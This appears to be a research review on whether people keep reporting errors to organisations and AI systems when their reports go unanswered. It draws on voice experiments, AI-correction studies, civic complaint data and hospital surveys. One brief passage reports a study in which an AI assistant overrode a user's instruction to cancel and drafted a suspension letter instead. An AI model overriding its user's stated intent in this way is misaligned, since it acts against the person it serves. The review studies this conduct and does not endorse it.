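Older experiments on fairness examined how people feel when they can give their opinion but don't get what they want. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had 179 undergraduates work towards a goal that an experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change the goal, still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. A greater sense of control explained some but not all of the benefit of speaking.

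People therefore seem to value being heard partly for its own sake. In the reporting rule, being heard could add to what the clerk gets from commenting, even if the code stays the same, or strengthen her sense of duty. A vendor that can't change the code might keep her commenting by showing that someone had considered her comments. However, Lind, Kanfer and Earley measured how fair people thought the procedure was, not whether they would speak up again.

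*When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* describes two laboratory experiments in which people could speak either before or after a leader made a decision. When the leader was confident, people who could speak only after the decision felt worse and were more willing to withdraw than people who could speak before it. When the leader was unconfident, the timing made no such difference. One possible reason is that people expect a confident leader to be able to act on what they say, so they mind more when their chance to speak comes too late.

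In one factory experiment, asking workers for their views helped even after a decision about their pay had been made. Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2017), in *More Money, More Problems?*, studied an Indian garment firm where more workers quit after a scheduled wage rise. Workers were more likely to quit if the rise was further from what they had expected. Just after the rise, the researchers surveyed randomly chosen workers about their job conditions, supervisors and overall satisfaction. The survey almost entirely removed the extra quitting. Quitting matters to employers in a way that ratings of fairness may not. Still, staying in a job is different from reporting problems in it, and the workers may have hoped that the firm would act on their answers.

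Having a say can also improve people's relations with the decision-maker. In an economic experiment in *How voice shapes reactions to impartial decision makers* (2013), subordinates who could state their opinion before a decision were kinder to the decision-maker afterwards, whatever the decision was. This suggests that a clerk might forgive a vendor for deciding against her if the vendor asked for her opinion first.

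But people who think a procedure is fair don't necessarily use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but speaking did not. Whether they spoke depended partly on how much influence they thought they had. So an insurer could add a comment box and find in a survey that staff consider the process fair, yet receive hardly any comments.

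### When being asked makes a refusal worse

The psychologist Robert Folger found that consulting people can also make them less satisfied with an unfair outcome. In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979), he and his colleagues let some people state their views, then gave them and the others an unfair outcome. On its own, having a say made the outcome easier to accept. But when people learned that a peer also considered the outcome unfair, those who had stated their views were less satisfied than those who had not. Researchers call this the frustration effect.

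According to Folger, people resent an outcome more when they can easily imagine that a proper procedure would have given them a better one. A peer's agreement makes this easier to imagine, because it suggests that the decision-maker heard a good argument and disregarded it. Without it, a person can still suppose that she was wrong or that the matter had another side.

This could well apply to AI errors, which often affect everyone who uses the system. If every clerk in the office has seen the wrong physiotherapy code, they can confirm to one another that the vendor is refusing a reasonable request. An invitation to comment might then annoy them more than having no comment box. A reason for the refusal, such as the contract clause, could help by giving the whole office grounds to think the vendor was right.

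Andrieu and colleagues invited all of their participants to make suggestions, so they can't tell whether asking for suggestions and rejecting them is worse than never asking. Their participants also didn't learn what others thought of the rejected ideas. Both comparisons would be easy to add to an experiment of this kind, and they matter to a company deciding whether to collect comments that it has no staff to read.

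### Powerlessness and openness to input

People may also expect to be ignored before anyone has ignored them. In *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison and See summarise three studies they carried out with Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries. They found that people who felt they had less power than others at work were more likely to keep quiet about problems. This effect was weaker when people saw their supervisor as open to input.

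Morrison gives two reasons in Fox Business' *Why Employees Won't Tell You What They Really Think*: people who feel powerless are less confident that speaking up will make a difference, and more likely to see it as dangerous. Powerlessness thus lowers P and raises C in the reporting rule, so we can't tell from the finding how much of the silence came from futility and how much from fear. The finding also concerns how powerful people feel, not how they react to a refusal. Repeated refusals may well make people feel powerless, but that would need a separate test.

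Asking for input more often may not always get people to speak up. *When Inviting Voice Backfires* reports repeated surveys of people in their daily work and an experiment with written scenarios. People felt inspired and spoke up when a leader who didn't seem dominant asked for input, but the same request from a leader who seemed dominant made them anxious, and they kept quiet. A clerk might also become anxious and keep quiet if the team leader who chose the AI system asked her what she thought of it.

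How a leader behaves after someone speaks up also affects whether that person does so again. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When and why does voice sustain or stop*, using an experiment in the United States and a survey in China that questioned people at two points in time. Humble behaviour by the leader encouraged people to speak up again, and abusive behaviour discouraged them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to humility narrowing the power gap between leader and employee, and abuse widening it. The clerk using the comment box meets neither humility nor abuse, so any effect of ignoring her has to come from the lack of a response.

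Random assignment gives good reason to believe that repeated rejection itself made people less willing to offer another suggestion, at least to the same researchers within the same fifteen minutes. But none of the students in Andrieu and colleagues' experiment were in quite the same position as the clerk, who receives no answer and sees the same error come back. The rejected students received an answer each time, and the students without news had no evidence that their ideas had failed. An experiment could combine silence with evidence of failure by having people correct software that then repeats its mistake without explanation.

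## Experiments in which people correct an AI system

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, came close to such an experiment. They asked 153 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check software that supposedly used AI to find human faces in photographs. The software drew boxes around faces but sometimes missed one or boxed something else. Everyone marked whether the software had handled each image correctly, and about half also fixed its mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this half that the software would learn from their corrections between the three rounds of 30 images, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly updated. They told the others only that researchers would receive their answers at the end.

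The software didn't actually learn anything, because the researchers had placed every box beforehand. They also varied whether accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over the three rounds, stayed at 80 per cent, or fell from 90 to 70 per cent. Everyone saw errors in 18 of the 90 images, so only the timing of the errors differed.

Some people redrew boxes for two rounds and then saw the software do no better, which gave them reason to think their corrections were useless. Honeycutt and colleagues expected them to lose trust in the software, as people in human teams do when a leader ignores their input, and expected people who saw it improve to gain trust. But whether or not the software improved, people who made corrections trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked images. Making corrections explained about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

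Among people who made corrections, those who saw the software improve agreed more strongly that it used their information correctly than those who saw its accuracy stay the same. So their sense of influence depended on whether the software improved, but their trust did not detectably depend on it. The reporting rule depends on perceived influence, so measuring trust may be a poor substitute for measuring reports. But only about 26 people made corrections in each accuracy condition, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of being ignored on trust.

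Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember errors more easily when they correct them, because redrawing a box takes longer than approving a correct one. After sixty corrections, the insurance clerk might likewise think her model is worse than it is, even if the vendor had used them all.

### Telling people that the system learns

The people who made corrections in 2020 did more work than the others, and they also believed that the software would learn from it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested these two differences separately in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. In their Experiment 1, 107 people checked three rounds of 30 images with accuracy fixed at 80 per cent. Some redrew boxes and others only marked images. In each group, the researchers told some people that the software would update itself from their responses, and others that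 their responses would go to researchers for quality control.

| | Redrawing boxes, compared with only marking images | Believing the software learns, compared with believing it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perceived accuracy | No significant difference (p = 0.050) | No significant difference (p = 0.676) |
| Perceived change over the rounds | Significantly more negative | No significant difference |

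The paper's abstract, however, states that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. That was the result in 2020, but in Experiment 1 neither difference was significant, and accuracy never changed. The difference in perceived accuracy was close to significant, though the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057, not 0.050. The significant result was that people who redrew boxes thought the software had got worse over time.

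The right-hand column is weak evidence that people don't care whether an AI system uses their corrections. The people who supposedly had influence gave an average rating of only 4.71 to the statement that the system correctly used their feedback, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. The others had no reason to feel ignored, since quality control is also a use of their corrections. With about 53 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in trust only if that difference was at least half a standard deviation.

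Honeycutt and colleagues also took two of their four groups from the 2020 data and recruited new participants only for the other two. Each side of every comparison in the table has one old group and one new group, so a general difference between the earlier and later recruits should roughly cancel out. That difference would not cancel out in a test of whether believing that the software learns matters more to people who redraw the boxes. This is probably the more interesting question for the clerk, but we can't answer it cleanly from this experiment.

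### Correcting a text classifier

In Experiment 2, 144 people checked software that classified passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook and showed the five words that had most influenced each decision. The classifier was real this time, but the researchers had deliberately made it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history. One group only reviewed the output for quality control. A second group corrected wrong classifications, and a third also edited the list of words. The researchers told the second and third groups that the software would learn from their input, although it didn't.

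Making corrections had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. In all three groups, people thought the software became more accurate with each round of 15 passages, although its accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. Everyone had seen the passages in the same order, so the later passages alone might have made the software seem more accurate. Experiment 3 varied the order for 94 students from a computer science department. They also thought the software improved when it had not, and making corrections again had no significant effect on their trust.

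Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast with the face detector to how objective the task is. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so redrawing boxes feels like correcting a faulty machine's mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history, so editing the list feels more like bringing the software closer to their own view.

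The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within a single task, and that the word lists also explained the software's decisions, which the boxes did not. Their earlier idea about memory might explain the contrast on its own. Redrawing boxes took extra effort only when the software was wrong, which drew attention to its errors, whereas people could also edit a word list when the classification was right. The second group's results also fit the newer explanation poorly. Correcting classifications that had only one right answer should have made its members trust the software less, but they showed no significant loss of trust.

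All of these experiments required people to give feedback, so nobody could stop, and the researchers never told them that their corrections were discarded. The researchers measured trust and perceived accuracy, neither of which shows whether people would report the next error. Distrust could even increase reporting, because a clerk who distrusts the model may check its codes more carefully than one who trusts it, and so find more errors to report.

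### When chatbots don't follow corrections

People can stop correcting a chatbot at any time, and many do. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks.

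People usually started by repeating or rephrasing the request. This often failed, and one person complained that the chatbot "apologized but repeats the same answer". People then started a new conversation, tried another company's model, or accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves. One person would stop giving feedback if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice, and another would abandon the task after 15 to 20 minutes.

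One person came closest to the reporting rule, saying that after learning that a certain task takes seven prompts, they probably wouldn't even try any more. This person carries a low P from one attempt to the next, as the clerk does with her comments. The inexperienced users often gave up because they didn't know they could give the chatbot feedback. Nobody had ignored them, so a better response to corrections would not have helped unless someone had also told them they could correct the chatbot.

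Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4 per cent contained feedback. Many of the other conversations may have contained nothing to correct, so this figure doesn't measure how often people report errors they notice. The interviews suggest that people hold back feedback because the chatbot loses track of the goal, its answers are hard to check, and users struggle to explain what is wrong.

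*RecalibrateGPT* (2026) describes a survey in which 12 people who used chatbots at least five days a week gave 96 examples of corrections they had retyped. The survey covered only frequent users, so it can't show how common it is for people to stop using chatbots because corrections don't work.

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, an interface that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Users could comment on particular passages, compare versions of an answer side by side and ask how the model had interpreted their feedback. Twenty people each did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT.

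| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback messages that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback messages that said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback messages that were clearly worded | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
| Average length of a feedback message | 242 characters | 585 characters |

People gave more specific feedback when FeedbackGPT made it easier. Their messages were also longer, but some of the extra length may come from the passages they highlighted, which FeedbackGPT added to the messages. Sharma and colleagues recommend showing people how a system uses their feedback, but they tested all the new features together, so the improvement could have come from seeing the effect of a comment or from being able to highlight a sentence.

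A correction in a chat also differs from a report in who benefits. The user wants a better answer now and may not care whether the company learns of the mistake. If she gets a good answer by opening a new conversation, the company may never find out about the mistake.

### Speaking up to an algorithm

Some evidence suggests that people would rather raise a problem with an algorithmic boss than a human one. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues ran three experiments on a Chinese survey platform. They asked people to imagine an employee whose boss was either a human manager or an AI system called Leaoid, with power over tasks, appraisals and pay. In one scenario, the employee works in an electronics factory, where the boss has designed an unclear work process and asks whether anyone is dissatisfied. Participants rated their willingness to speak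 up from 1 to 9.

| Scenario | People | Algorithmic boss | Human boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in three kinds of workplace | 186 | 7.13 | 6.70 |
| Unequal division of work | 99 | 7.15 | 6.26 |
| Conflict between colleagues | 99 | 6.96 | 6.63 (not a significant difference) |
| A flawed investment plan | 453 | 7.26 | 6.96 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the preference to fairness and safety. An algorithm has no authority to defend and is unlikely to look for a selfish motive behind a complaint or label someone a troublemaker. In the investment scenario, people rated the algorithmic boss as fairer (7.53 against 7.05) and felt safer with it (7.11 against 6.59). Those who saw their boss as fair tended to feel safer, and those who felt safer were more willing to speak up. After the researchers accounted for fairness and safety, the difference in willingness to speak up to the two bosses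 almost disappeared. However, they measured all of this in one sitting, so the sequence from fairness to safety to speaking up comes from their theory. They suggest that the advantage is offset in conflicts between colleagues because people doubt an algorithm can help.

These experiments are mainly about fear. In the last two, Wang and colleagues statistically adjusted for how well people thought the boss could handle suggestions, which removes much of the effect of futility. The imagined boss always invited opinions and had no chance to ignore any. In the reporting rule, a less threatening recipient lowers C. If the clerk's C fell from 3 to 2, she would stop after six ignored comments instead of three. An organisation might therefore receive more reports at first by having staff report to software, but staff might still stop later if their reports changed nothing.

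Seeing algorithms as fair could also make people complain less, because someone who accepts a wrong decision as fair has less reason to report it. In six scenario experiments, more than 2,500 people accepted negative decisions more readily from an AI system than from a human manager (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, 2026).

The good impression also may not last if the system disappoints people. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (2026) reports that employees thought algorithmic managers less fair when they broke promises about practical exchanges, such as pay, than when they broke promises about the working relationship, especially if the system had no human-like traits. People also saw systems without these traits as more rigid. Ignoring a report after inviting it is arguably a broken promise too. Wang and colleagues expect that the sense of fairness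 could fade as people get used to working with algorithms.

### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly ignored people's corrections to an AI system and then measured whether they reported its next error. Recent experiments measure other behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid for the chance to use an AI tool that draws diagrams. Those who had seen it make one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. This shows that errors make people value a tool less, but it doesn't show whether people would report them.

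*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), an experiment with 360 people, comes closer to this report's question because the AI assistant overrode what the user had asked for. In one condition the instruction was to cancel, but the assistant wrote a letter asking for a suspension, and 75 per cent of people sent it. Eleven of them still said at the end that they wanted to cancel, so they had either missed the change or let it pass. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction. Yang didn't measure whether anyone would have reported the assistant.

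Researchers who study how people train software agents with praise and criticism count how much feedback the trainers give. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, by Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, notes that trainers give a lot of feedback early on and very little later. They may have given up, but they may also be tired or adjusting to the agent's behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people training a virtual dog tended to praise an action if the dog had behaved badly before, and to criticise the same action if it had behaved better. A decline in feedback over time is therefore weak evidence that being ignored has discouraged trainers.

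In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) found that people trained an agent for longer and gave it more feedback when it displayed information about its performance or its uncertainty. Displaying uncertainty produced the most feedback, but the agent ended up performing worse. An experiment on error reporting should therefore check whether the reports are useful as well as count them.

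In a more decisive experiment, researchers could hire people for two weeks to check billing codes from an AI model. In the first week, the model would keep making one recognisable mistake, such as giving the wrong physiotherapy code. Workers would correct the codes as part of their job and write one required comment about the mistake, so that everyone had given some input. Any further comments would be optional and take a minute of unpaid time. The researchers would randomly assign workers to four groups. They would use the first group's comments and tell the workers, use the second group's without telling them, reject the third group's with an explanation, and ignore the fourth group's without a reply. Where they fixed the reported mistake, they would introduce a different one that occurred equally often, so that all workers had the same number of errors to find. A fifth group would have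 no comment box in the first week, which would show whether inviting comments and ignoring them is worse than never asking for them.

In the second week, everyone would check the same codes from a new model, with the same planted errors, and could comment on them. Half of each group would send their comments to the old vendor and half to a new vendor with a good record of fixing what people report. The main outcome would be the reporting rate. A worker's corrections show most of what she noticed, but a discouraged worker might see an error and leave it. To detect this, the researchers could stop her at random moments and pay a small bonus for saying correctly whether the last code was right.

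| What workers do after silent disregard, compared with visible use | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Report less to the old vendor but equally often to the new one | They have learned to expect little from the old vendor |
| Report less to both vendors | They have become helpless, or doubt that any vendor will listen |
| Notice fewer errors but report the same share of them | They check less carefully |

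To test whether AI makes a difference, the researchers could repeat the procedure with codes from human coders who make the same mistakes. They would need to count everyone they assigned, including people who quit. They could also avoid deceiving participants by telling them at the start that the vendor will act on only some comments and answer only some.

If half of the workers reported a given error when their input was visibly used, and 40 per cent did so when it was silently disregarded, the researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 1,900 people in all five groups, before splitting the groups between vendors or adding human coders. Paying them 15 dollars an hour for an hour a day over ten days would cost nearly 290,000 dollars in wages alone. A company that already employs clerks could run a simpler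 version much more cheaply by fixing every serious error and randomly choosing which clerks get a reply.

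## What records of public complaints show about later reporting

Services that take complaints about potholes and broken streetlights have for years collected much of the evidence that researchers lack for AI systems. They store the date, place and description of each problem, any later notice that it was fixed, and every further report from the same account. Researchers can therefore see whether people reported again after a repair or without one, and don't have to rely on what people say they would do. SocietyWorks, which supplies councils with a professional version of FixMyStreet, says people sent more than 1.1 million reports through the two versions in 2025.

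However, complaint records contain only the problems people reported. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, describe this as the basic difficulty in measuring how many fallen trees and power lines go unreported. FixMyStreet likewise warns analysts that a rise or fall in reports doesn't directly indicate more or fewer problems. The records can show whether a person reported again, but not how often she reported the problems she noticed. A resident who reports nothing for a year may have given up, or may have seen no more potholes. Quick repairs also leave residents with fewer problems to report, so the records may understate how much repairs encourage people to report.

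### Reporting again after a repair

Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto tested their reporting rule on 399,364 reports that 154,957 people sent through FixMyStreet between 2007 and 2013. More than half of them sent only one report, and one user sent 2,108. In the raw data, 24.1 per cent of people whose first problem was marked "fixed" reported again, compared with 13.6 per cent of the others.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of repairs, because reporters themselves had recorded about 80 per cent of them. Someone who returns to the site to record a repair is already more involved than someone who does not return. Sjoberg and colleagues therefore dropped everyone who had marked their own first problem as fixed. They counted a repair only if the council or another user recorded it within 35 days, and a second report only if it came after those 35 days and within a year of the first report, so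 that the repair always preceded the second report. This left 78,626 people, of whom 3,655 had a recorded repair.

An estimated 18.2 per cent of people whose first reported problem was fixed reported again, compared with 11.6 per cent of those whose problem was not, a relative difference of 57 per cent. If the repairs caused this difference, fixing the first problems of 100 people would lead about seven more of them to report again. The estimates adjust for the date of the first report, the local council, the type of problem and whether the person attached a photo.

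But people whose problems get fixed may differ from others in ways that also affect whether they report again. A resident who describes a pothole clearly, for example, may get it filled sooner and be more likely to report again anyway. Attaching a photo is a rough sign of this kind of resident. People who attached one were more likely to report again, but allowing for this did not greatly reduce the estimated effect of a repair. Some people might also report minor problems that are common and easy to fix. To check this, Sjoberg and colleagues sorted the reports into 187 categories instead of six, and the estimated effect (a coefficient in their statistical model) fell only from 0.532 to 0.501. Neither check would identify people who also phone the council regularly. Other users, rather than the council, recorded many of these repairs, so the results may also reflect differences between streets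 with many active users and other streets under the same council. Sjoberg and colleagues accept that they can't establish cause and effect.

Gaps in the records probably bias the estimate in the other direction. *Do photos help resolution of FixMyStreet reports* (2020), by mySociety, the charity that runs the site, calls user-reported fix rates inconsistent. Some people in the "no repair" group must have had a repair that nobody recorded, and another 4,134 had one that was recorded only after the 35 days. If these repairs encouraged people too, the true difference is larger than the estimate.

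It is less clear whether one early success has a lasting effect. Sjoberg and colleagues write that a repair had only a small effect on the total number of reports over the following year, smaller than the effect of attaching a photo. But their table of results contradicts this. It gives a coefficient of 0.684 for repairs, which would mean about twice as many reports, and 0.456 for photos.

People who don't report problems give a similar explanation. In a British survey that LocalGov (2022) described, the most common reason for not reporting was that an earlier report had never led to a repair, although the main reason among 18- to 24-year-olds was not knowing how to report a problem.

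### Councils before an election

To separate the effect of a repair from the character of the person who requested it, researchers need something that makes a council respond faster regardless of who is reporting. In *The Effect of Election Proximity on Government Responsiveness and Citizens' Participation*, Dipoppa and Grossman (2020) used the timing of local elections, which varies between English districts. They found that councils dealt with FixMyStreet requests faster in the months before an election, and that residents also sent more requests then. The increase in requests came from the districts where the council was more responsive.

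Politicians elsewhere also seem to try harder when they need votes. Christensen and Ejdemyr examined millions of service requests in US cities and found that service improved late in the term in districts whose representatives were seeking re-election.

It is less certain that faster service caused the extra requests. An election campaign can prompt requests by reminding residents of potholes, even if the council repairs them no faster. Dipoppa and Grossman's finding about responsive districts is evidence against this, since a reminder should work in unresponsive districts too. But a district with a hard-fought election might have both a more responsive council and more campaigning. The extra requests may also have come from people who had never reported before. In that case, they show that people report more when they expect better service, but they provide little evidence about how a person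 reacts to being ignored.

### Silent disregard in Kampala

*Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma* (Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs, 2019) came much closer to testing silent disregard. The researchers recruited residents of Kampala, Uganda, to answer text-message questions about rubbish collection for the city authority. Over eight weeks in July and August 2016, 2,866 people received 15 questions. The researchers randomly chose which zones of the city would get a response. In those zones, the authority made weekly plans to deal with the problems people reported. Participants there received a phone call after a month and two to five extra texts a week telling them that the authority was using their answers in its plans.

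In the other zones, nobody acknowledged the reports, and the authority didn't receive them until the eight weeks were over. People there still got new questions and a weekly chance to win about ten dollars of phone credit.

About a third of the participants had joined in November 2015 for an earlier round of questions, and the rest were new. *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma* gives separate results for the two groups. The last column below includes the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data.

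| | Ignored | City responded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier recruits who sent any report | 17.5% | 26.7% | 9.2 points (3.6 to 14.8) |
| Reports per earlier recruit | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0.71 (0.28 to 1.14) |
| New recruits who sent any report | 34.4% | 38.8% | 4.4 points (−1.1 to 9.8) |
| Reports per new recruit | 2.13 | 2.29 | 0.16 (−0.27 to 0.59) |

Earlier recruits sent 79 per cent more reports when the city responded, but this was less than one extra report each over eight weeks. Among new recruits, the difference could easily be due to chance.

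Buntaine and colleagues think the earlier recruits reacted more strongly because they had had longer to revise their beliefs about the city. That would fit the reporting rule, P × B > C, in which P changes with each experience. However, the difference between the two groups is uncertain, since the published intervals imply a p-value of about 0.08. If people were revising their beliefs from week to week, the effect should also have grown during the eight weeks, but among earlier recruits it was 79 per cent over the whole period and 78 per cent in the last two weeks. This is a weak test because the final questions asked for written descriptions and drew few answers. Another possible explanation is that the earlier recruits had already been through a round without such responses, so more of them had lost interest and could be won back.

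The extra reports also included more unusable ones. A response from the city brought in about 0.55 extra messages per person: 0.19 that the researchers had to discard, 0.24 that they could use only after cleaning them up, and 0.12 that they could use as they stood. An insurer that starts answering its clerks may likewise need more time to sort their comments.

Buntaine and colleagues also tried to increase reporting through people's ties to their community. In their first experiment, with 1,034 people, reporters nominated by neighbours sent an average of 0.52 reports, compared with 0.43 for those recruited in the street, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, neither nomination by a local leader nor telling reporters that the leader would announce their names at a meeting made a detectable difference. However, only 38 per cent of the leaders the researchers reached afterwards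 had made the announcement. If these methods were meant to find or create people with a stronger sense of duty, any effect was too small to show up in the number of reports.

Five weeks after the questions stopped, the researchers reached 1,584 participants. Those who had received responses trusted the government no more than the others and were no more willing to volunteer for another reporting scheme. People seem to have learned something about this channel but little about the government in general. The result also counts against learned helplessness, because if eight weeks of silence had made people generally passive, they should have been less willing to volunteer.

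The city combined its messages with repairs, so the experiment can't show what a reply achieves on its own. It does show that silently ignoring people's reports can lead them to report less than they would if they saw their reports being used, at least if they have been asked for reports before.

### What bystanders learn

A repair can also affect people who never asked for it. For *Broken Cities*, Trucco (2017) worked with the government of Buenos Aires on 1,096 unresolved complaints about broken pavements, each from a different person and about a different block. The government first repaired the pavements in 509 randomly chosen complaints, leaving the other 587 for later. Trucco then counted new complaints on these blocks and the adjoining ones, excluding complaints about earlier pavement repairs.

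In the first month, the repairs increased complaints by about 20 per cent. Trucco estimates that deciding to repair all 1,096 pavements would have raised that month's complaints in these areas from 2,383 to 2,922, or about one extra complaint for every two repairs. The increase was about as large on adjoining blocks, where the government had repaired nothing. It disappeared after the first month, but complaints didn't then fall below normal, so people weren't just complaining earlier.

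The people who had asked for the repairs complained more about faults in the repair itself, but Trucco found no significant rise in their requests for other work anywhere in the city. The extra complaints came from other residents. Complaints from people with no complaint on record since January 2013 rose by about 42 per cent, while those from people who had complained before rose by about 12 per cent, a rise that could be due to chance.

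This fits poorly with the simplest reading of the FixMyStreet result, that a repair turns the person who requested it into a regular reporter, but the two can be reconciled. The complaints in Buenos Aires had been open for 270 days on average, so a repair was weak evidence of an attentive government. The complainants were also more experienced than FixMyStreet's first-time users. Each had made about three contacts about streets, pavements, trees and lights in the previous six months, so one more success would change their estimate of P only slightly. Trucco also followed people for a month after the repairs began, whereas Sjoberg and colleagues followed them for most of a year.

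Trucco used older city records covering 22,315 blocks to check whether the roadworks only reminded neighbours of other things that needed fixing. Complaints rose only after repairs that residents or their local representatives had requested. Repairs initiated by government officials had no effect on complaints, and neither did work by gas, water and electricity companies, which also dig up pavements. It isn't obvious how neighbours would know who had requested a repair. The person who complained may have told them, or residents may ask for repairs that their neighbours care about more.

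The effect was also smaller where the complaint had waited longer, and was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. Trucco takes this as a sign that neighbours judge the government by its speed. But the random schedule moved the start of repairs by less than twelve weeks, while people had filed the complaints over 20 months. Most of the variation in waiting time therefore came from when people complained, and blocks with very old complaints may differ in other ways.

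If people learn from how an organisation treats their neighbours, one person's experience can affect whether the whole group complains. Trucco models this with residents who complain only if they expect a response and a government that responds only if enough of them complain. The same neighbourhood can then settle into a stable pattern of either many complaints and many repairs or few of each. When both are low, a small burst of repairs raises complaints temporarily, but a large enough burst can move the neighbourhood to the pattern with many of each.

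An office could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the insurer has 30 clerks who each write one comment a month, and the vendor pays someone to read the comments only in months when at least 20 arrive. If every clerk writes, the vendor reads all 30 comments and the clerks have reason to continue. If a bad month leads 12 clerks to stop, only 18 comments arrive and nobody reads them. The remaining clerks then see their comments ignored and stop too, although they had no earlier problem with the vendor.

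Trucco's experiment shows encouragement spreading from blocks where complaints had gone unanswered for months. It didn't start with a well-served neighbourhood and then ignore a complaint there, so it doesn't show whether discouragement spreads too. The woman in Milliken and colleagues' interviews who kept quiet after a co-worker had raised the same matter in vain is a single example of discouragement spreading. In Kampala, Buntaine and colleagues found no effect of the city's responses on reporters in other zones, but the texts were private, so people outside a zone had little chance to learn that the city was responding.

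### From potholes to AI errors

In mySociety's interview *We can all be improvers of our built environment*, a keen FixMyStreet user says the most satisfying thing is to report a problem and return a few days later to find it fixed. That user can see a new paving slab, but the insurance clerk can hardly tell a retrained model from the old one. Repairs probably encourage people less when they can't see them, so the 57 per cent from FixMyStreet is more likely to be too high than too low for a model that improves gradually.

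The clerk also has to connect the improvement with her report. In Buenos Aires, neighbours saw the gas company's work on the pavement and complained no more than before. An improvement in a vendor's routine update could have as little effect on the clerk, even if she notices it, because she has no reason to think that comments contributed to it.

Her colleagues have even less chance to learn from her success. FixMyStreet displays every report on a public page, and anyone can walk past a new pavement, but clerks usually can't see what others have entered in a comment box. But all the clerks run into the same wrong code, so news of a fix would matter to the whole office. That may also tempt them to leave the commenting to somebody else, since one successful comment would help everyone.

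Of these cases, Kampala's is the most like the clerk's. The city repeatedly asked people to report problems, and they learned what happened to their reports largely through text messages, which a software vendor could send just as easily. But most of the Kampala recruits never sent a report, whereas the clerk is paid to check codes and corrects them every day. Residents who report rubbish anonymously also don't risk annoying a team leader, so these studies show little about how fear affects reporting.

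Some fixes to AI systems are nearly as easy to notice as a new pavement. Suppose the vendor adds a fixed rule that always gives home physiotherapy the right code. If the clerk sees forty such claims a week and one in ten was miscoded before the rule, a week without errors would have happened less than 2 per cent of the time. After one such week, she can therefore be fairly confident that somebody has fixed the problem. The evidence from street repairs should apply best to fixes like this, which remove a mistake completely, and less well to retraining that only makes it rarer.

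## Surveys and interviews with hospital staff and other workers

Complaint records can show that people stopped reporting, but not why. Researchers have asked hospital staff about their reasons. Hospitals expect staff to report incidents such as a wrong dose or a patient's fall so that the hospital can prevent the next one. Staff often complain that they hear nothing back, but they also mention fear and lack of time, so it is difficult to tell how much each matters.

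### Feedback and reporting in an Ethiopian hospital

Yalew and Yitayew (2021), in *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals*, surveyed 291 nurses, doctors, pharmacists and other staff at a hospital in Dessie, Ethiopia. They asked three questions about whether people disclosed their own errors, and counted only the 36 people who answered "always" to all three as "high" reporters.

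| | High reporters | Others | Odds of being a high reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived a lack of feedback | 5 | 69 | 5/69 = 0.072 |
| Did not | 31 | 186 | 31/186 = 0.167 |

Dividing 0.072 by 0.167 gives an odds ratio of 0.43. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups were equally likely to be high reporters. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 1.16, so the raw figures are compatible with no difference. After Yalew and Yitayew adjusted for age, training, several fears and whether people thought reporting reduces errors, the odds ratio fell to 0.3, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.90.

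That result depends on very few people. If 11 of the 74 people who perceived a lack of feedback had been high reporters, instead of 5, the two groups would have had about the same share of high reporters. The adjusted model also estimates eight coefficients from 36 high reporters. That is fewer than five per coefficient, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten.

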